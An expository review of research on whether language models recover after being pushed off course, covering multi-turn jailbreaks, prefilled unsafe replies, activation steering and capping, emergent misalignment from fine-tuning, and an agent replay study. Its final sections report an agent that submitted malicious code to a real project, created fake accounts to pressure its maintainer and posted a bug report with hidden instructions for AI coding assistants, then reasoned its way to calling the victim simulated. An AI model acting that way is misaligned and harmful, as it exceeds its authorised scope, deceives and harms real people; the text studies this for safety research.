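Replies can also become safer for a reason unrelated to recovery. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, to attack nine other models. Each conversation lasted ten turns and had one of 70 harmful aims. Three judge models scored the replies for harm from 0 to 5.

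When DeepSeek-R1 was the attacker, harm scores gradually declined after a successful attack. DeepSeek-R1 had usually obtained the content it was seeking by then, and it either withdrew on ethical grounds or started summarising the target's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another attacker, often thanked the target and asked nothing more. When Grok 3 Mini attacked the same nine targets, it kept asking for further detail, and harm scores stayed high or kept rising. The declines therefore probably came mostly from the attackers' behaviour rather than from the targets recovering.

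A safe reply is evidence of recovery only if the model had a real opportunity to give an unsafe one.

An attacker's attempts can also weaken before it has succeeded. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) trained a Llama model to write attacks. In trial runs of more than about 15 turns, the attacker gradually stopped pursuing its goal and took on the friendly tone of the model it was attacking. By turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. The main experiment had 15 conversations of at most ten turns each. Targets that hadn't given way early on were refusing consistently by turns 6 to 10. The targets may have become more cautious, or the attacks may have become weaker. On three turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker refused to write an attack, which would make Gemini look more resistant than it was.

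A user losing interest can't explain the decline in safety that Salmani and Lewis found, because that would make the replies look safer.

Testers can avoid most of the problem by setting the user's messages in advance. Jamil and Schmitt (2026) did this in *TAF-MED*, using the same 500 three-turn conversations to test eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each conversation, a seriously ill person who plans to treat themselves asks for medication advice, then asks two follow-up questions with the same aim. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26% of first replies, 63% of second replies and 53% of third replies.

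Some of that last drop comes from conversations that returned to safe replies. After 2,521 unsafe second replies, the third reply was safe in 495 cases, or about 20%. The published totals imply that it was unsafe again in 70% to 75%. The rest were in a middle category of replies that disclosed relevant information without recommending a treatment. By comparison, the third reply was unsafe in only 17% of the 1,350 conversations that began with a safe reply and had no unsafe guidance on the second turn.

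So an unsafe reply was a strong sign that another would follow, but this doesn't show that the first caused the second. Among conversations that began safely, the share that later turned unsafe ranged from 24% for Grok 4.3 to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that nearly always gives unsafe replies when pushed will often give two in a row, even if the first has no effect on the second. The 20% doesn't measure only recovery either, because the third question differed from the second and may sometimes have been easier to answer safely.

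First replies were a decent but incomplete guide to which models would collapse later in the conversation. When models were ranked by their rate of unsafe first replies and then by their rate of later collapse, four of the 28 pairs changed order. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, in a test of traits such as flattery. Rankings on opening messages largely carried over to longer conversations, but Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from sixth to 14th.

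### How much one reply shapes the next

Researchers can estimate the probabilities s and r by recording the sequence of replies. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, asked three open models long series of similar questions and noted which replies were refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused again 90% of the time after a refusal and answered again 67% of the time after an answer. So a model that had just answered a harmful request refused the next one about a third of the time, without any reminder. If that rate is constant, a model takes three turns on average to recover.

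The two probabilities of repeating the previous kind of reply, 0.90 and 0.67, add up to 1.57. If earlier replies made no difference, a refusal would be equally likely after a refusal and after an answer, and the sum would be 1. In this simple model, the excess of 0.57 is the fraction of a reply's influence that remains after each further turn, so about 6% would be left after five turns. The influence probably fades more slowly than that, because Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back had some influence of their own. Refusal was the most persistent of the behaviours they studied. For factual errors, the sum was only about 1.1.

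However, neighbouring questions were similar by design, and a model that refuses one question about forgery will probably refuse the next one too, even in a fresh conversation. Simhi and colleagues checked for this in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing its replies to the same question after different kinds of previous reply. In this comparison, the sums for the two collections of harmful requests were only 1.17 and 1.05. These figures aren't directly comparable with 1.57, because the check used one model and only questions that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Still, they suggest that much of the apparent habit came from the similarity of the questions. That would also help explain why the persistence largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the topics. Their own explanation is that changing the subject weakens the influence of the earlier conversation.

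### After the user withdraws the pressure

For a chat model, the nearest equivalent of setting off a single charge comes from Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, though it concerns factual answers and not safety. A simulated user argues for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, more insistently each time, and then withdraws the pressure. Shnaidman measured what remained as

Δ = p(wrong answer after withdrawal) − p(same wrong answer in a clean conversation)

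where p is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. As in the J-2X tests, the system's own undisturbed behaviour serves as the baseline.

Shnaidman tested seven models on two sets of 500 questions. On the harder set, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% in a clean conversation and 92% under pressure. After the user asked it to ignore the earlier messages, the probability was still 75%. Qwen2.5-7B recovered much better on the other set, which covered common misconceptions. Its probability rose from 10% to 93% under pressure, then fell to 11% after the request. But on the harder set it fell only to 34%, so the model's recovery on one kind of question poorly predicted its recovery on another.

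Under the acceptance limit, a model counted as recovered on a question set only if it met five conditions at once, including an average Δ within 2.5 percentage points of zero and accuracy no more than one point below the clean figure. The table shows how many of the 14 combinations of model and question set passed after each attempt at repair.

| Attempt at repair | Earlier conversation | Recovered, of 14 |
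|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the pressure | Kept | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | Kept | 2 |
| System instruction to disregard it | Kept | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | Kept | 3 |
| Neutral summary | Replaced | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the factual task | Replaced | 12 |
| Deletion or truncation | Removed | 14 |

Deleting the argument was almost bound to work, because the weights hadn't changed and the model's input was then nearly the same as in a clean conversation. The more striking result is that the other requests had so little effect while the argument stayed in the context. In five badly affected combinations, the average Δ fell from 46 points with the full history to 41 without the most insistent message and 28 with only the mildest pressure left. It reached zero only when all the pressure was removed.

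Shnaidman also kept the whole history and added trusted evidence containing the correct information, which raised accuracy from 37% to 93%. This is only weak evidence that models tend to recover on their own, because they had just been given the answer. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the user's claims from that of the model's own wrong answers, because both remained in the history. All seven models are fairly small by current standards.

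There is some evidence of the same problem with harmful requests. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) continued conversations with older models after a single adversarial prompt had succeeded. On average, the models then answered 53% to 65% of related harmful follow-up questions, depending on the original attack, even though the follow-ups used no special technique.

### Does drift level off on its own?

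A model might also have a restoring tendency that pulls it back towards its task without help. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for one in ordinary work. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while the user made requests that conflicted with them. At each turn the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for a model that sticks to the goal. They measured the distance D with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

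D fluctuated around a level instead of growing without limit. To look for a restoring force, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above its estimated resting level, −a/b, and rise when it is below it. The fitted b was negative for every model.

Pure noise would give the same result. Suppose D took an independent random value each turn, with average m. After an unusually high value, the next would probably be lower, because high values are unusual. The expected change would be m − D, so a would equal m and b would equal −1. Without reminders of the goal, the fitted slopes were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, close to what such noise would produce. One slope with reminders was −2.44. Taken literally, that means D overshoots its resting level by more each turn instead of settling. The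 rewriting conversations had only eight turns, so odd slopes aren't surprising.

These results are reasonable evidence that drift stayed bounded for a few turns, but they can't show that the effect of a deliberate push would fade. Reminders helped somewhat, lowering the average D by 6% to 12% in simulated shopping and airline conversations, though in the rewriting task the estimated resting level of the largest Llama model rose slightly. A stable level can also be a bad one, just as an F-1 engine in full instability oscillated steadily.

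Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, report a less encouraging result, again without any adversary. They cut task instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, average performance was 39% lower than when the models got the full instructions at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a solution too early and then rely too heavily on their mistaken attempts.

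To test whether a model could recover, Laban and Hayashi added a final message that restated all the instructions. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o had scored 93 when it got the full instructions at once and 59 when they came in pieces. The restatement raised its score to 77, recovering about half the loss. By then the model had all the information it needed, so the remaining gap came from what had happened earlier in the conversation.

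*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to unreliability in the models themselves. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training closed 75% to 100% of the gap, although the smallest model lost some of its single-turn ability. Newer models still have the weakness. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which tested models including DeepSeek V3.2, reports drops of up to roughly 30% when the user's aims change partway through.

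### Turning back inside one answer

A model can also go wrong and recover within a single reply. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a bad start can lead the model further in the same direction. Testers can therefore create a well-defined push by writing the first few words of an unsafe reply, as if the model had already agreed to help, and letting the model continue. Because the excursion has already begun, the test mainly measures whether the model turns back.

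Qi, Panda and colleagues used this test in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which first appeared in 2024. They found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. Models that normally refused a request often completed a harmful answer when given its opening. As a remedy, they trained models on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals.

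Zhang, Chi and colleagues went further the same year in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. They trained models to produce a special token that discards everything written so far and restarts the reply. In their tests, unsafe replies from a Llama-3-8B model fell from 6.1% to 1.5%. This may prevent less harm when a service displays text as the model writes it, because the user may already have read the discarded part.

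Reasoning models can also recover between their reasoning and their final answer. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a way to train them to recover from unsafe reasoning. It defines the recovery rate as the share of cases in which a separate guard model flags the reasoning as unsafe but the final answer is safe. On two collections of jailbreaks, the trained models had a substantially higher recovery rate than the original models or those trained with competing methods.

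A higher recovery rate is encouraging, but each model started from its own unsafe reasoning, so the models may not have been recovering from comparable deviations. A tester could give every model the same unsafe passage to continue, and vary its length to see how far into a bad answer each model can still recover.

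## Disturbing a model's activations and weights

Pushes made through conversation are hard to rank by size. Testers with access to a model's activations and weights can also disturb those directly, and they can express the size of each disturbance as a number.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents the token as a long list of numbers, the activation vector, and each layer adds something to the list. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, so its activation vectors are arrows in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found a direction for betrayal by averaging the activations for 20 sentences such as "He betrayed my trust" and subtracting the average for 20 contrasting sentences.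 To steer a model, researchers add a direction like this to its activations while it runs:

h′ = h + kv

Here h is the activation vector at some layer, v is the direction, scaled to a length of one, and k is the strength of the push.

The number k resembles the size of an explosive charge because the tester can choose it in advance, repeat it exactly and raise it in small steps. But the same k can have very different effects, as Rocketdyne found with the weight of explosive. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) sets k as a multiple of the typical size of the activations at the chosen layer, much as engineers express an oscillation as a percentage of the average chamber pressure. Even this scaling doesn't make pushes equal. In a small model in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), activations were about 2.5 times as large at layer 24 as at layer 22, so the same setting pushed 2.5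 times as hard at layer 24 and the output became incoherent.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that as steering strength increases, the target trait usually becomes more marked and then fades, while coherence falls throughout. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3.5-27B while it answered 313 harmful requests. At a strength of 1, every answer was coherent and only one counted as misaligned. Only 63 answers were coherent at a strength of 3, and only four at 5. A useful push must be strong enough to have an effect but weak enough to leave a working model to test. Aerojet's largest charges were similarly too strong, splitting the tubes of the chamber. The 2026 paper doesn't report a sharp transition within the useful range, so it isn't evidence of a trigger threshold.

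Researchers usually steer a model at every token, so steering is more like a steady force than an explosive charge, which is over in an instant.

### Damping between layers

A brief disturbance can fade inside a model before the model writes a word. Hahami and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same text with and without a vector added at the words of one sentence. At each later layer, they measured how much of the difference between the two runs pointed along that vector. That amount decayed exponentially from layer to layer, as a small pressure wave does from cycle to cycle. The activations as a whole also moved back towards those of the undisturbed run.

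This is the closest parallel to damping in any of these experiments, but the disturbance fades across layers rather than over time. An engine can keep ringing until it settles, whereas a disturbance in this model has at most 32 layers in which to fade. The later layers also evidently passed on some information about the disturbance while the original signal was shrinking. When the researchers disturbed an early layer and asked the model which of ten sentences they had altered, it picked the right one up to 88% of the time.

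Other models differ in how well they recover. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes an early disturbance that turned a narrow part of the activations almost completely away from its original direction. In seven ordinary models, later layers brought it back to within two degrees of that direction. In GPT-OSS 120B, which uses only some of its weights for each token, it was still 4.7 degrees off, and up to about 30 degrees off on more varied prompts.

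*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) studies disturbances to the input text, such as replacing words with others that sound the same. By the last layer, Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B had lost between a fifth and three fifths of the resulting difference. Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B had lost almost none of it for five of the six kinds of change. This seems surprising, given that the vector injected into Llama-3.1-8B faded. One possible reason is that the model is supposed to use the information in altered words, while an injected vector matches nothing in the text.

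### Models that correct themselves while being steered

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, kept steering throughout each answer and examined what the models wrote. They asked five models to explain topics from mathematics to housekeeping while pushing them towards an unrelated subject. Most of the directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, many of them with a recognisable meaning. For each feature, the researchers adjusted k until the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. This matched the pushes by their effect, an approach that Rocketdyne's results support.

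In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards the topic of body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

Such corrections were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, improved in under 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures would exclude a model that drifted back to the question without saying so.

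| Llama-3.3-70B | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with 26 features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

To trace the effect, McKenzie and colleagues compared answers paired with their own questions to the same answers paired with the wrong questions. They found 26 features that responded differently to the two. Switching these off reduced successful corrections by about a quarter, but switching off 26 random features of similar activity did not, so the 26 features do contribute to correction. They probably aren't dedicated detectors of off-topic answers, because about half of them were at least as active when the answer was on topic.

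A further experiment comes closer to testing recovery after a push has ended. The researchers gave the model the opening of an off-topic answer as if it had just written it, then let it continue without steering. The model restarted its answer in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In comparable answers with the steering left on, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded in about half of them. The off-topic text alone could therefore prompt a correction, and continued steering made corrections rarer and less successful. Even with the steering off, however, the model usually didn't explicitly restart.

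The model also seemed to stay on the subject better after it had corrected itself. On a separate relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 on average. It scored 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage supplied by the researchers, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own correction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may help, or that correcting sets off some internal process. Selection may explain part of the gap, since the 447 answers in this comparison seem to be ones in which the correction worked.

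*Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models trained to detect injected steering vectors became easier to steer and complied with more harmful requests. The trained models detected vectors for new concepts with up to 95.5% success. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), OLMo-2-32B had a tool that removed the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns when researchers steered it strongly in a negative direction, roughly towards unpleasantness, compared with about 7% for random directions. Using the tool removes the disturbance, so this result doesn't show whether the model can settle after one.

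McKenzie and colleagues didn't steer their models towards harmful content. A model that detects off-topic text about body positions in an answer about probability may not detect a gradual slide into dangerous advice, which can stay on topic throughout.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction with more bearing on safety. Developers train a chat model to play a helpful assistant, but the model can play many other characters. The researchers had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and jester, using five system prompts per role. They kept only the answers in which the model played the role, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's default character. The result is the Assistant Axis, and a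 model's position along it measures how close the model is to its default character.

Steering supports this reading. When the researchers pushed models away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, and Qwen 3 32B invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Pushing them towards the assistant end made harmful answers less common. But the axis doesn't measure harm, since the roles of angel and demon lie about equally far from the assistant and the demon gives more harmful answers.

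To see what moves a model along the axis in ordinary use, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their default character during coding and writing tasks. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about whether AI is conscious. But *ContextEcho* (2026) found that some of 23 frontier models drifted substantially in far longer coding sessions, and that condensing the earlier context didn't reliably reset them.

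The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation. This suggests that a model will return to its normal range if the user changes the subject. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it moved far from the assistant end and gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's position gradually returned to the normal range. But when the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs, so its activations had recovered before its behaviour did. This is only one conversation, and Qwen needed the user's helpful questions to return. In conversations where a user kept pressing a delusion or withdrawing from other people, the models stayed away from the assistant end.

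### Capping, and how far it resembles a baffle

Lu and colleagues then stopped the models from moving too far. Their method, activation capping, changes the activation vector by the rule

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is now the Assistant Axis, h·v is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the position is 7, the rule adds 3v and brings the position up to 10. If the position is 12, nothing changes.

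The researchers applied the cap at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character. The cap cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance in tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time on the three uncapped models, so a 60% cut would still leave harmful answers to about a quarter to a third of them. The researchers chose the best of many settings by their results on these tests, so the cap may do slightly worse on new prompts.

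Like a baffle, a cap is a permanent fixture that limits one kind of motion, but the mechanisms have little else in common. A baffle acts on a wave over many cycles, while a cap overwrites a number. A capped model can't leave the permitted range along the axis, so there is no recovery time to measure. Capping therefore adds resistance and limits damage, but it doesn't show whether the model would recover without the cap.

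A cap is also suited only to certain conditions, including the language used to set it. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed Qwen's axis separately in 31 languages. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the Spanish axis scored 0.91 against the English one and the Swahili axis scored 0.38. In all 30 languages other than English, Qwen's ordinary state lay below the limit set with English data. An English cap would therefore alter the model's activations in those languages even when nothing had disturbed them.

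### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Developers can also disturb a model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that answered users' requests but contained security flaws they hadn't asked for. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

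In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance. They varied the size of the push by mixing good and bad examples. Broad misbehaviour appeared once a quarter of the health examples were bad, or three quarters of the code examples. A "toxic persona" feature inside the model, associated with morally dubious characters, was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. Steering the original GPT-4o along this feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models the other way suppressed the misbehaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did much the same in four open models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports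 less success: steering a misaligned Llama towards honesty only cut its misaligned answers from about 41% to between 21% and 24%.

Wang and colleagues also found that a small amount of training on good data could reverse the misalignment. After 35 training steps, each on four examples of secure code, GPT-4o's misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5% in the same number of steps, although that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

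This is repair rather than damping. An engine that settles after a charge does so on its own as it runs. A model's weights don't change while it answers questions, so a misaligned model stays misaligned until someone retrains it, which is more like Rocketdyne fitting a new injector. It's useful to know how much retraining the repair takes, but needing only a little doesn't make a model stable. With steering, by contrast, the model computes fresh activations for every new token. Once the steering stops, the push affects the model only through the text so far and the activations stored for that text, so the model has a chance to recover unaided.

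The repair may also be slower and less complete than it looks. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and even protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers evened out the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the second round could make the model behave badly again. They tested one model and mainly one kind of advice, so this doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, but it is a good reason to check the example lengths there too.

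Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour that standard tests had missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of program code, as in the insecure-code training, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training hid much more misbehaviour. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions and 22.3% of the time with the code prompt.

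A model whose behaviour has fully returned may still differ from one that was never disturbed. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained a model on film reviews, then trained it back until its behaviour score matched the original. When the first round of training was longest, the restored model still gave the words of those reviews about 13% more probability, on average, than the original had. It also relearned the first behaviour faster.

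### Elasticity and the state a model returns to

Safety training is itself a small push compared with pretraining. A model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text in pretraining, and developers then use far less data to make it helpful and safe. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour under further fine-tuning.

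They compare the two bodies of data to two springs joined end to end. If you pull on the pair, the same force acts on both, and the softer spring stretches more. In their theory, the amount of data plays the part of stiffness:

force ∝ amount of data × change in the model's fit to it

If a model has seen 1,000 times as much pretraining text as safety data, then a small amount of new training should disturb its fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. The derivation relies on strong simplifications, such as a particular distribution of probabilities in the data, so the factor of 1,000 is at best a rough guide. In experiments, Ji and colleagues found that the effects of safety training faded quickly under further fine-tuning, then more slowly as the model neared its pretrained behaviour. The reversion was stronger in larger models and in those with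 more pretraining. They also report that models with deeper safety training reverted faster when trained in the opposite direction.

This matters for any test of recovery, because a language model may return to behaviour its developer was trying to train away. A quick return is not reassuring if the model goes back to helping with any request. Pretraining text contains all sorts of characters. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of the features behind emergent misalignment, they found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The text also contains better characters. When Lu and colleagues steered pretrained models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models described themselves more often as therapists and consultants.

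Models don't always revert. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning models on about 728 million tokens of harmless conversation would return them to the level of misalignment they had shown after pretraining. They generally stayed where the later training had left them. This may be consistent with the earlier work if models revert easily when new data push them in that direction and otherwise stay as they are. If so, elasticity is mostly a matter of how easily someone can undo safety training, and "spring" is slightly misleading, because a stretched spring pulls back without help.

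## Do agents recover after misconduct has begun?

An agent on a long task usually does harm in several steps, so it has several chances to change course. Testers can use a continuation test to see whether it does. They place the model partway through a task, attribute improper earlier steps to it, and record what it does next. This is the agent equivalent of giving a chat model the opening of an unsafe reply.

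A pass or fail score for such a test combines four outcomes: whether the agent stops the misconduct, admits it to the people in charge, undoes it, and avoids repeating it. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an agent that plants a malicious file and then moves on has stopped, but it hasn't told anyone or removed the file.

When an agent's history grows too long for its context during a long task, the software around it usually has the model summarize the work so far and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Editing the summary is a convenient way for testers to add the improper steps to the model's record of its own past.

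### The incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got the material for its continuation test by accident while running a capture-the-flag exercise in July 2026. In this kind of exercise, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its usual practice, and the safeguards against misuse for hacking were off.

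In the worst case, described in AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, an average of about two per affected run.

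The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### What the replays varied

AISI then replayed the incident with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the internet. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) compacted the transcript when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. The model had already posted a false bug report on the maintainer's project, with hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that read it.

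The original summary called the real people "personas", which suggested that they were part of the exercise. The researchers corrected this and then added up to 16 clarifications. For example, they told the model that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, that the attack would affect real people, and that it wouldn't even lead to the hidden data. The model then resumed the task for up to 50 turns. Each model had 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

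The clarifications made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 in place, it continued in each of 25 runs. By the method used earlier for small samples, the recovery rate could still be as high as about 11%.

A direct order worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to reverse what it had already done, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find even those three concerning, but note that instructions about scope would normally come from the system prompt or the user. A model might reasonably give less weight to a line in its own notes.

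The researchers also asked the models direct questions at the same point in the task. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task from the same summary, it attacked, so a test made up of such questions would have missed the problem.

Five other models, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked when they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap depends on how the question was worded. When models were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

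Mythos 5 also got worse during the attack. In the 25 runs with every clarification, the researchers questioned it after each turn, and the longer the attack lasted, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Nothing it had seen seems to justify the change. A judge model concluded that the tool results in 18 of the 25 runs were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and that only one run contained evidence for a link.

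Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. For example, it cited the project's file for a Claude coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers have such files. It also cited the clock showing the year 2026, although that was the correct year.

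The replays really were simulated, so a model that said so was right about its situation, though not about the maintainer. But Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of runs whether its tool results were simulated, and it had made the same claim in July, when the person it was attacking was real.

### Starting an attack and continuing one

In a larger experiment, AISI tested how often models would start such an attack. It generated 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed honest attempts, and gave each model between 200 and 500 runs. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it held back, and how it behaved in the replays.

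| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back | Continued the attack in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Always, even with all 16 clarifications |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | Left out of main analysis |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | Often |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Often |
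| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Often |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Often |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Never |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack in 500 runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so about once in 300. But both often continued an attack that the summary attributed to them. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can be good at resisting a push but bad at recovering from one. A developer who looked only at the second column would see little difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

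The two experiments aren't perfectly comparable. A model that starts from a summary of someone's half-finished attack has less left to do, and a replay counted as continuing even if the model only prepared its next move. By that broad measure, the attack continued in 42% of all 2,250 replays with ten models. If Mythos 5 continued in nearly all of its 225 replays, the other nine models averaged about 36%.

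An agent's reason for holding back matters because an agent deterred only by an obstacle may go ahead once the obstacle is gone. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to be difficult. An agent that stops because it can't create an account hasn't recovered, just as a chat model hasn't recovered when the user stops asking.

The comparison also suggests that a general assessment can miss large differences between models. Before these tests, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In AISI's scenarios, the rates were 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of context before finishing 153 of its 200 runs.

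Anthropic's newer models did better, but it isn't clear why. They suspected that their alignment was being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues don't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains it. GPT-6 Astra's results are even harder to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

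### Agents that stop but leave the damage

In the replays where models did not continue the attack, they typically left their earlier actions in place. The false bug report stayed on the maintainer's page, where a coding assistant could still read its hidden instructions. A pass-or-fail score would count most of these runs as successes.

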